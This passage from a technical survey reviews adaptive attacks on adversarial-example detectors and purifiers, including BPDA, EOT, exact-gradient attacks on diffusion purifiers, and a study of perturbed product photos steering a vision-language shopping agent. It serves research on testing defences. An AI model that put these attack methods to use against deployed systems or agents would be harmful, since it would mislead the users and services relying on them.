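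Hu and colleagues' *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) tries to close this gap with two tests. A normal image should keep its prediction under noise, and a few gradient steps should be enough to turn it into an adversarial example. An image deep inside a class passes the first test but fails the second, and an image right at the boundary does the reverse. Hu and colleagues attacked the defence using a loss with four unweighted terms, and the defence held up well.

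Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler method. They ran PGD to get a very confident adversarial example and drew a straight line from it to the original image. They then used binary search to look for a point on the line that passes both tests. If a point was too deep inside the wrong class, they moved it towards the original, and if it was too sensitive to noise, they moved it back towards the adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, this reduced both the defended classifier's accuracy and the detection rate to 0%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 1%.

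### When fooling the classifier alerts the detector

If the terms of a joint loss are badly balanced, the attack can fail and make a weak defence look strong. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls the typical failure "perturbation waste". The attack uses up its perturbation budget making the image look even more normal to a detector it has already fooled, and has none left for changing the label. The right balance may also shift during the attack, so that no fixed weight works throughout.

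Their remedy is to work on one goal at a time. If the classifier doesn't yet return the target label, the step lowers the classification loss. Otherwise, it lowers the detector's score. But the two goals often conflict, and each step can then undo the last. They therefore also tried removing from each step the part that affects the other goal. With u as the gradient of the classification loss and v as the gradient of the detector's score, the step on the classifier follows

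u − (u·v / ‖v‖²) · v

which is at right angles to v and so leaves the detector's score unchanged for a small enough step. (The paper's formula has the projection the wrong way round, though the text makes the intention clear.)

In the plane, suppose the attack has reached (0.47, −0.2), where the reconstruction error equals the threshold of 0.1. The system's score is still positive, at 0.17. The step that lowers the score fastest would also move x₂ further from the line and trigger the detector. The orthogonal step changes only x₁ and leads straight to (0.3, −0.2), the nearest successful point.

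Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors that nobody had broken before. The table gives the success rate of targeted attacks that change each pixel value by at most 0.01 (about 2.5/255), when the detector may flag 5% of normal images. An attack counts as successful only if the image gets the target label and passes the detector.

| What the detector examines | Highest success the designers found | One goal at a time | With orthogonal steps |
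|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of "honeypot" patterns planted in training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Activations in the classifier's dense layers | 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Disagreement with a classifier that sees a transformed image | 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels (ImageNet) | 3% | – | 99% |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. At the same limit, it still succeeded 62% to 98% of the time when the thresholds were so strict that the detectors flagged half of all normal images.

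Neither version of the attack is always better, as the dense-layer detector shows, so an evaluator should run both. The last row is a less direct test than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues did not attack the published detector itself. They replaced its ensemble of linear classifiers with a small neural network trained on the same pixel statistics, and showed that those statistics are easy to fake.

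### Training the detector against the attack

Some detectors have kept part of their robustness under adaptive attack. *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin and colleagues, 2020) trains one detector per class to reject attacked images from all other classes. In one version, a separate classifier picks the label, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. In the other, the image gets the label of the class whose detector gives the highest score.

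Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to survive. The only flaw they found was in the loss its designers had used to test it. Once an image was misclassified, the designers' attack raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, but only the predicted class's detector can accept the image. The attack could therefore optimise its loss fully and still not get the image accepted. (DDAD's published attack has a similar fault, because it raises the statistic it should lower.) Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised only that class's detector score. With 5% false positives on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a separate classifier and from 55% to 37% for the other. More steps and restarts lowered robust accuracy by only one more point.

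So 37% may be close to the true figure, which is far better than the other detectors' results but still lower than what ordinary adversarial training of the classifier achieves. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to a single detector. In each round of training, an attack changes the images to fool the detector, and the training then adjusts the detector to catch them. Unlike MagNet, this method depends on the particular attack used in training.

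## Testing when gradients are blocked, random or costly to compute

To minimise a joint loss, an attacker needs its gradient through the detector, the transformation and the classifier. This gradient is easy to compute through MagNet's autoencoders, but later defences block it by rounding pixel values, randomise it by adding noise, or make it slow to compute by running hundreds of steps per input. An attack that follows a wrong gradient can fail even when many adversarial examples exist, which makes the defence look robust. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

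Gradients can be hard to use or compute for several reasons. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A random transformation gives a different gradient on every run. A long chain of steps can make the gradient vanish or explode. Computing the correct gradient may also need more memory than the tester has, so the tester uses an approximation.

### BPDA and EOT

Let g be the transformation and ℓ(z) the classifier's loss on a transformed input z = g(x). By the chain rule,

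∇ₓ ℓ(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ℓ(z)

where the Jacobian J_g is the matrix of derivatives of every output value of g with respect to every input value. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, replaces only that matrix:

1. Run the real transformation to get z = g(x).
2. Compute the gradient ∇ℓ(z) of the classifier's loss at z.
3. Multiply it by the Jacobian of a smooth substitute h that behaves roughly like g.
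4. Take a PGD step with the result, and repeat.

The simplest substitute is the identity, h(x) = x. Step 3 then changes nothing, so the attack applies the gradient computed at the transformed image directly to the original image.

In the plane example, suppose the defence rounds both coordinates to the nearest 0.1. The gradient at the clean input (0.6, 0) is zero, so PGD never moves the input and the tester records perfect robustness. BPDA with the identity moves the input in the direction that lowers x₁ + 3·x₂. After a distance of 0.16 it reaches (0.549, −0.152), which the defence rounds to (0.5, −0.2), and the label flips. Without the rounding, the attacker needed a distance of 0.19, so the defence has made the system slightly weaker.

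Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over the defence's random draws t, and estimates the gradient from H of them:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/H) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tₕ(x)), y)

The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, H, so averaging 200 draws gives a gradient about 14 times less noisy than a single draw but takes 200 times as much computation. Testing a defence that is both random and impossible to differentiate requires both averaging and BPDA, with BPDA applied inside each draw.

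Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in 2018 and re-tested nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. PixelDefend was among the six, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN was the one they broke partly. They found adversarial examples among its generator's outputs, so even a perfect projection onto those outputs would not have stopped the attack. In practice, the search for the nearest output is imperfect, which hindered the attack and limited its success to 45% of the MNIST digits.

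### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Four years later, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which was tested at 2/255.

| Defence | What it adjusts for each input | Running time | Claimed | Re-tested | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
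| Stable neural ODE | features, by solving a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | the classifier's activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Hedge Defense | pixels, to raise the loss of every class | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary layer | pixels, to raise confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | pixels, so that two altered copies get matching predictions | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
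| Manifold transformation | pixels, to make a discriminator accept them as clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | pixels, to lower an attack detector's score | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive reversal | pixels, to restore natural relations between images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Score-based purification | pixels, along the score | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

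(The 34.5% for closed-loop control is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the original test. The defence's designers had reported 50%.)

Five of the nine defenses were built on classifiers that were already robust. None of these five improved its classifier, and four made it slightly worse. The other four defenses were built on classifiers with little or no robustness, and only one of them made its classifier much more robust.

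Yoon, Hwang and Lee tested their score-based purifier using BPDA with the identity, but each purification step is just a pass through a network, so an attacker can compute the real gradient. Ten steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with 200 random draws per step, reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. Lee and Kim later measured 33.5% with their own attack, so the 33.7% figure is well supported. It is a real gain over 0%, but far below the accuracy of adversarial training.

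The AID-purifier uses a detector to transform inputs by searching for a nearby image that the detector accepts, which is also what an attacker does. It lost about 5 points on CIFAR-10 but helped on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the static model had 10.5% robust accuracy and the defended one had 25.0% after 1,000 attack steps. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training gives over 40% on SVHN.

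### A checklist with warning signs

Croce and colleagues end with recommendations for testing such defences. In order, with the fault that each step can expose, they are:

1. **Transfer attacks from the static model.** Include the perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label. By default, the AutoAttack library returns the unperturbed image when its attack fails or when the classifier was already wrong. On a robust static model, most of the "attacked" images are then clean. The warning sign is that AutoAttack appears weaker than plain PGD. The stable neural ODE scored 60.9% on images transferred with AutoAttack and 52.2% on images transferred with AutoPGD. It is also worth transferring from other models, since the static model may have masked gradients of its own. That was the case for the manifold transformation.
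2. **Run attacks that only send queries.** Square uses the confidence scores and RayS only the labels. If the defence does no better than the static model under RayS, as with the anti-adversary layer, the apparent gain came from distorted scores.
3. **Run a strong gradient attack on the whole defence**, with several losses and restarts. A one-step attack that beats a many-step attack is a sign of bad gradients. The designers of self-supervised purification had seen this in their own results.
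4. **If the gradient fails, try BPDA with several substitutes.** A large difference between substitutes means that at least one of them is misleading. Against self-supervised purification, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the last, and accuracy fell to 3.7%.
5. **Average over the randomness, or remove it by fixing the seed.** Comparing the two shows how much of the robustness comes from chance. Contrastive reversal had 58.4% with randomness and 56.4% without.
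6. **Build an attack for this particular defence.** It should do more damage than the general attacks. When it does less, as in the original tests of contrastive reversal and the AID-purifier, the attack is at fault.

### Why the identity is a bad substitute for a diffusion model

BPDA works poorly when its substitute is a poor approximation of the real defence. The perfect projection in the plane, for example, sets x₂ to zero, so the real gradient of the combined system points along x₁, and the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.6. With the identity as substitute, the attack follows the classifier's own gradient, (1, 3). Most of that movement is along x₂, which the projection erases, so the attack has to travel 1.90 before the label flips. A tester who limited perturbations to 1 would wrongly conclude that the defence had held.

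*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation for images. Blurring and JPEG compression return something close to the input, so the identity function approximates them well, but a diffusion purifier makes large, structured changes even to a clean image. The paper supports this with response maps for one image, and measured accuracies agree with it. In Lee and Kim's test on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy under BPDA, but 46.8% when the attack used better gradients.

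Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found an even larger gap, with 86.1% under BPDA and 41.8% with exact gradients.

### Getting the gradient of a long purification

DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal state at every step, which soon exceeds a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this memory problem with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation to recover the gradient. The method is exact in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.

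Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in far fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients on this shortened purifier and tests the resulting adversarial examples on the full one. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with the surrogate. The robust accuracy of guided diffusion purification (GDMP) fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% with the surrogate.

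They also found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT using the same kind of gradient. They therefore advise against relying on AutoAttack to test random purifiers, although it remains the usual choice for static models.

*DiffAttack* (2023) addressed the memory problem by splitting the purification into segments and recomputing them one at a time. It also added a loss that pushes the intermediate images away from where they would normally be. It reported 46.9% for DiffPure, about the same as Lee and Kim's result.

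Du and colleagues instead use gradient checkpointing, an established technique that gives exact gradients. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each step. On the way back, the attacker reruns one step at a time and multiplies:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

where xₜ is the image with t steps still to go. Memory on the graphics card stays constant however long the purification is, and the running time roughly doubles. With these gradients, DiffPure kept 42.8% accuracy, and a similar purifier with a discrete diffusion model kept 35.3%.

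When Du and colleagues ran Lee and Kim's surrogate on the same 510 images, DiffPure's accuracy was 50.6%. Exact gradients lowered it by about 8 points more, but took 18 minutes per image, compared with 4 for the surrogate. A developer could reasonably tune the defence against the surrogate and use the exact attack only for the final test.

The largest drop was for a purifier that takes 1,500 small noisy steps downhill on a learned energy function. Its accuracy fell from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.1% with exact gradients. This was a version that Du and colleagues had trained with a smoother activation function, because the published network's second derivatives are zero, which blocks the exact-gradient attack. The published network still scores 53.5% under BPDA, but it is probably no more robust than the smooth version. Transferring attacks from the smooth version to the published one would test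 this directly.

### Errors in "exact" gradients

Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, went through earlier implementations and found several faults:

- The random draws ran one after another, so testers used few of them and got noisy gradients.
- A standard solver library rounds the time steps, so the backward pass could evaluate the network at slightly different times from the forward pass.
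- Some purifiers consult the original image throughout the reverse process, and no earlier implementation had carried the gradient along that route.
- A later attack had implemented Lee and Kim's surrogate incorrectly.

The third fault matters most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. An attack that ignores the guidance has no usable gradient. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%. After restoring the missing gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% when the system took a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.7% when a single failure among the 128 counted as a successful attack.

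They also present a theorem that an attack with correct gradients steers the diffusion model itself into producing adversarial images. The theorem nearly restates the chain rule, since it describes the network's response to its input as a change in the network's parameters. But the underlying point is sound, because a purifier is a neural network and can be fooled like one, as APE-GAN's generator was.

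### How many purifications to score

A random purifier can lead to different labels for the same image. Suppose an attacked image gets a wrong label with probability q when the tester purifies it once. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one success, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. If the system takes a majority vote over ten purifications, at least six must lead to a wrong label for the attack to succeed.

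| Chance of failure per purification | One purification | Any of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | almost 100% | 85% |

Which column to use depends on the application. A spammer can resubmit a message as often as they like, so a filter that purifies once should be judged by the "any of ten" column. A system that votes should be judged by the last column, and its evaluation should include the extra computing time.

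Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification underestimates the risk that an attacker will succeed by resubmitting the same image. Results based on one purification per image are also noisy. When Du and colleagues repeated a test three times on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image and from 55% to 58% with 50 purifications per image.

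Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If an attack stops at the first wrong label, that label may have been due to chance. Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack against DiffPure, saved the final images and purified each of them 50 times. DiffPure's accuracy was then 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% reported at the time of the attack.

The figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 therefore vary with both the gradient and the scoring:

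| Tested by | Gradient | Attack | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | AutoAttack | one purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | identity (BPDA) | BPDA with EOT | one purification | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | PGD with EOT | one purification | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps | one purification | 48.1% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | AutoPGD with EOT | average of 50 | 42.8% |
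| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 100 steps | majority of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | AutoAttack, 100 steps | all ten must be right | 17.2% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier and only 256 images, so small differences mean little. Still, DiffPure scored between 39% and 48% in four tests with good gradients, run by three groups, when the label came from one purification, an average or a vote.

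Researchers still disagree about whether an attack should average gradients over all random draws, as EOT does. DiffHammer argues that averaging mixes useful gradients with misleading ones, and its attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to break. Kassis and colleagues reply that such refinements add nothing once the gradients are correct, and that the remaining differences are noise. Their own results are mixed. With corrected gradients and the strictest scoring, DiffPure kept 10.2% accuracy under DiffHammer and 17.2% under the standard attack. That gap is 18 images out of 256, which is large for noise. On GDMP with a majority vote, the standard attack was stronger, leaving 16.8% accuracy compared with 25.4% under DiffHammer, so a careful tester would run both.

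### Smooth perturbations

Majority voting gave DiffPure back some of its robustness, and Kassis and colleagues suspected that the reason lay in the perturbations. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, so their perturbations look like fine noise, which a diffusion model is good at removing. They therefore built an attack that passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters and learns a separate filter for every pixel. The attack minimises

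attack loss + c · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 )

where LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to a person. There is no limit on the change to any single pixel.

Even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 0%. In a separate test on 64 images, Wesego and Rooshenas also measured 0.0% accuracy for both DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in a single step.

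An adversarially trained network fell to 0.8% under the same attack, so this result doesn't show that diffusion purification is worse than adversarial training. The attack falls outside the budgets that either defence was built for. The result is still evidence against the hope that projecting onto the data manifold would stop every kind of small perturbation.

### What transfers between purifiers

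Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested how much it helps a service to keep its purifier secret when an attacker knows the classifier but has no access to the purifier. They computed attacks through a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50, the perturbation budget was 4/255, and every system in the test labelled the clean images correctly. The table gives the attack's success rate for five of the eight.

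| Purifier in use | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA through the light purifier | Real gradients through the light purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| Sample-specific noise | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The average over all eight was 79.5%. The 80.4% in the paper's abstract also includes the classifier without a purifier. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image and needed no queries to the target.

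Attacks transferred much better from strong purifiers to weak ones than the other way round. Attacks computed through the mean filter fooled the Gaussian filter almost every time but DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues think that few perturbations can survive a strong purifier, and that those that do can also survive weaker ones. If so, choosing at random among diffusion purifiers would fail for the same reason as MagNet's random choice of autoencoder.

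The last row shows a risk for defences that adjust their strength to the input. Sample-specific noise injection did as well as DiffPure against the simple attack, but the attack computed through the light purifier succeeded against it on 91.2% of all the images tested. This may be because the attacked images look clean enough to receive only light purification, though the experiment didn't check this.

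### Purifiers that have held up better

Some purifiers have done well in serious tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked purifiers built from learned image compression, with full access to the defence. Purifiers with blurry or artificial-looking reconstructions failed, while those with realistic ones were much harder to attack, and the study found no sign that masked gradients were responsible. The result is worth following up, but DiffPure's outputs are realistic too, and it looked hard to attack until attacks used better gradients.

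Purification has a new use in software agents that act on what they see on a screen. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent sees a shop page with five products and must pick the one requested. An attacker who supplies one of the wrong products alters its photo so that the agent picks it. The changes may reach 64/255, which is visible, and the attacker optimises them to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply.

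The best purifier was a version of Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion method, shortened to four network evaluations. It lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3 points and kept accuracy on attacked pages at 85.0%. JPEG compression, coarser colours and added noise kept accuracy on attacked pages at 40.0% at most, using settings that lowered clean accuracy by no more than 3 points. The test used only 60 attacked pages, so the 95% interval for the 45-point gap runs from 31 to 56 points.

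Diffusion purifiers usually shrink the image to 256 × 256 pixels first. On photographs containing text that the agent had to read, this shrinking alone lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles instead lowered it by only 4.0 points.

In these tests the attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, so the 85.0% is a grey-box result at best. An attacker who knows the defence can do much better, as tests of JPEG compression show. In an earlier attack on the same family of models, which Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker optimised through the compression, success rose to 53.3%. Even a rough guess at the defence helps the attacker. JPEG at quality 20 kept 70.6% accuracy on the text photographs when the attacker had prepared for qualities of 60 to 95, but 58.5% when the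 attacker had also prepared for lower qualities.

Lin and colleagues also describe an attack that optimises through the purifier, and they check it in two ways that other testers could copy. They run the attack for three times as many steps to see whether it has converged, and they confirm that accuracy never rises as the attacker's budget grows, since a rise would be a sign of masked gradients.

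### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks are the natural baseline because they need only one pass per image and have ordinary gradients. The table compares the main defenses, which all use classifiers of the same size, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three adversarially trained networks | 87.5% to 88.6% | 65.0% to 66.0% | PGD, 20 steps |
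| DiffPure, average of 50 | 93.3% | 42.8% | AutoPGD with EOT, exact gradients |
| Lee and Kim's eight rounds | 90.2% | 55.8% | PGD with EOT, surrogate |
| TARO, two noise levels | 90.6% | 71.1% | AutoAttack with EOT, full gradients |
| TARO with a model of perturbations | 91.0% | 87.5% | AutoAttack with EOT, full gradients |

Apart from TARO, the purifiers in the table score at least 9 points lower under attack, although they do better on clean images. NADD's 59.5% under PGD with EOT is closer but still lower.

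TARO's lead needs more testing because both results come from AutoAttack, which overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 17 points in Lee and Kim's comparison. Nobody seems to have tested TARO yet with PGD, EOT and exact gradients together. The version with a model of perturbations also kept 90.1% accuracy under the smooth attack that reduced DiffPure's to zero. That is the most impressive result for any purifier here and the one that most needs independent testing.

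The usual argument for purification is that it doesn't depend on the type of attack, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against the type used in training. Nie and colleagues' figures supported this, but they predate the better gradients, so the advantage is probably smaller than they suggest. Purification does worse than networks trained for the Euclidean norm when attacks are measured in that norm. At a budget of 0.5, such networks reach 85% to 86% accuracy, while DiffPure reached 77.7% in Du and colleagues' test.

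### Automating the attacks

AutoAttack automated the testing of static models, but in every re-test in this section a person had to find out what was wrong with the gradient. *AutoAdvExBench*, released by Carlini and colleagues in March 2025, measures whether a language-model agent can do this. The agent receives the code of a published defence and has to produce adversarial examples that break it. The best agent design at the time broke 75% of the simplified exercises but only 13% of the real defences, whose research code is much messier.

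That figure is well over a year old, and coding agents have improved so much since then that it is probably a poor guide to what they can do today. A builder can try one with little effort. If the agent finds an adversarial image, anyone can check that the image is within the budget and that the system gets it wrong. Failing to find one is weak evidence of robustness, though, because an agent can make the same gradient mistakes as the people whose tests later proved too weak.

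## What can be proved about detecting and repairing inputs

Adaptive attacks have broken most of the detectors described so far and weakened most of the purifiers. Some of those failures came from specific design choices, such as MagNet's tiny autoencoders, and a better design might avoid them. Others follow from the geometry of the problem, so they affect every defence of this kind.

### Errors on the data surface itself

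The exact data manifold of photographs is unknown, so nobody can check directly whether an attacked photograph has left it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses artificial data with a known manifold. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

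*Adversarial Spheres* describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It made no errors on 20 million new points. The paper then attacks the network with a version of PGD that moves the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so the result is always a possible data point with the same true label. This attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

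Errors can be this rare and yet this close because nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. But even a cap that holds only 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

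Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong and n is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability q. With 500 dimensions and 1% errors, the limit is 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall below two in a million. The limit applies to every classifier, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to it.

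A perfect projection can't repair these errors, because the attacked point is already on its sphere and the projection returns it unchanged. A detector that measures distance to the data also misses them, because that distance is zero. The projection can repair errors off the surface, such as when an attacker moves a point from the inner sphere out to a radius of 1.1.

The errors still come from the classifier, not the data. A simpler network, which computes a weighted sum of squares, learned the task perfectly from unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres that needs only a modest amount of data. It uses the distance between two random points, which is about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. A defender who could compute the perfect projection wouldn't need a network, because a point's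 distance from the centre gives its label.

Images may be less constrained than the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and had an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So a classifier on MNIST could become much more robust without making fewer ordinary errors.

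### Adversarial images on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the manifold assumption on images. In one of their datasets, a known program shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They attacked classifiers with PGD and searched for the image nearest to each adversarial image that the program could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

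This is good evidence for the assumption behind MagNet, and it suggests that a perfect projection would undo such attacks. But the projections used information about the original image, and a defender sees only the attacked one. For the letters, the search kept the original's class and typeface fixed, and for EMNIST the approximation was centred on the original image. The attack also was not designed to get past a defence, and it stopped as soon as the label changed.

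Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They trained one generator per class, with a decoder that turns a short code z into an image, and searched for a change ζ to the code that would

maximise L(f(decoder(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ 0.3 in the maximum norm

Stutz and colleagues searched for on-manifold adversarial examples using a separate generator for each class, which is meant to preserve the true label. They found such examples in every dataset, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The examples change the content of the image, for instance by removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. With more training data, the classifier made fewer ordinary errors and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold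 adversarial examples are generalisation errors. Projecting these examples onto the manifold cannot repair them, because they already lie on it, so the remedy is a better classifier.

Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε, and a perfect projection then maps the attacked image to the nearest point on the manifold of clean images. Since x is on the manifold, the projection moves the attacked image by at most ε, so the result is within 2ε of x. If the classifier is right at every manifold point within 2ε of x, the projection stops every attack with budget ε. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to steer the projection to a point where the classifier is wrong. A learned manifold adds errors of its own, such as the adversarial examples that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found among Defense-GAN's outputs.

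### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked images instead of labelling them correctly gains a defence at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget, if computing time doesn't matter. Many designers have turned to detection because refusing an attacked image seems easier than labelling it correctly.

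Suppose a detector and classifier together work on an input x up to distance ε. This means that the system accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to ε/2. Given an input x̂, it does the following:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, return the label.
2. If not, search the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any point that the detector accepts, and return that point's label.
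3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

To prove this, let x̂ be within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the label of x̂ is correct, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find an accepted point within ε/2 of x̂, because x itself is such a point. The search may find a different point x′, but x′ is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′, the label of x′ must be correct.

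Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flips among the three copies but correct only one.

The converse also holds. One can turn a classifier that is robust up to distance ε/2 into a detector for distance ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. If this detector accepted an attacked version of a clean input x with a wrong label, the midpoint between the two inputs would have the same wrong label. But the midpoint is within ε/2 of x, so this would contradict the classifier's robustness at x. The detector also rejects clean inputs on which the classifier isn't robust.

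The search in step 2 may be impossible to carry out. It covers a ball in thousands of dimensions, and the detector is usually a neural network, so gradient descent can miss the accepted points. The AID-purifier runs a practical version of this search, but its detector isn't robust, so the nearest accepted image can have the wrong label.

Under the theorem, a strong claim about detection implies an equally strong claim about classification, though the classifier may be too slow to use. This doesn't rule out good detectors, but Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier should surprise people, because the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data, not computing power. Adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, and the theorem's construction needs no extra training data. This argument rests on experience,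 and someone may yet find a way to use more computing time to gain robustness.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For most of them, the claimed robust accuracy is 100% minus the sum of the false positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's clean error rate. This may count some inputs twice, so these values are minimums. The table's last column gives the accuracy of the best classifiers Tramèr could find, attacked with half the budget.

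| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0, Euclidean | 67% | 54% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.7, Euclidean | 90% | 66% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 2.9, Euclidean | 75% | 30% |
| Ma and Liu (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 4/255, maximum norm | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, maximum norm | 66% | 79% |

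The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Weak testing is a more likely explanation, since most of the designers had tried only fixed attacks. One paper claimed that its MNIST detector could withstand perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

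The same check applies to MagNet's results. On CIFAR-10, MagNet had a clean accuracy of 86.8% and handled every image produced by the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.05. If this held for all attacks, it would imply that a classifier exists with 86.8% robust accuracy at 0.025, or about 6.4/255. According to Tramèr, the best classifier without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 4/255.

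Passing this check does not prove that a detector works. The claim by Roth and colleagues was modest enough to pass, but an adaptive attack reduced their detection rate to 0%.

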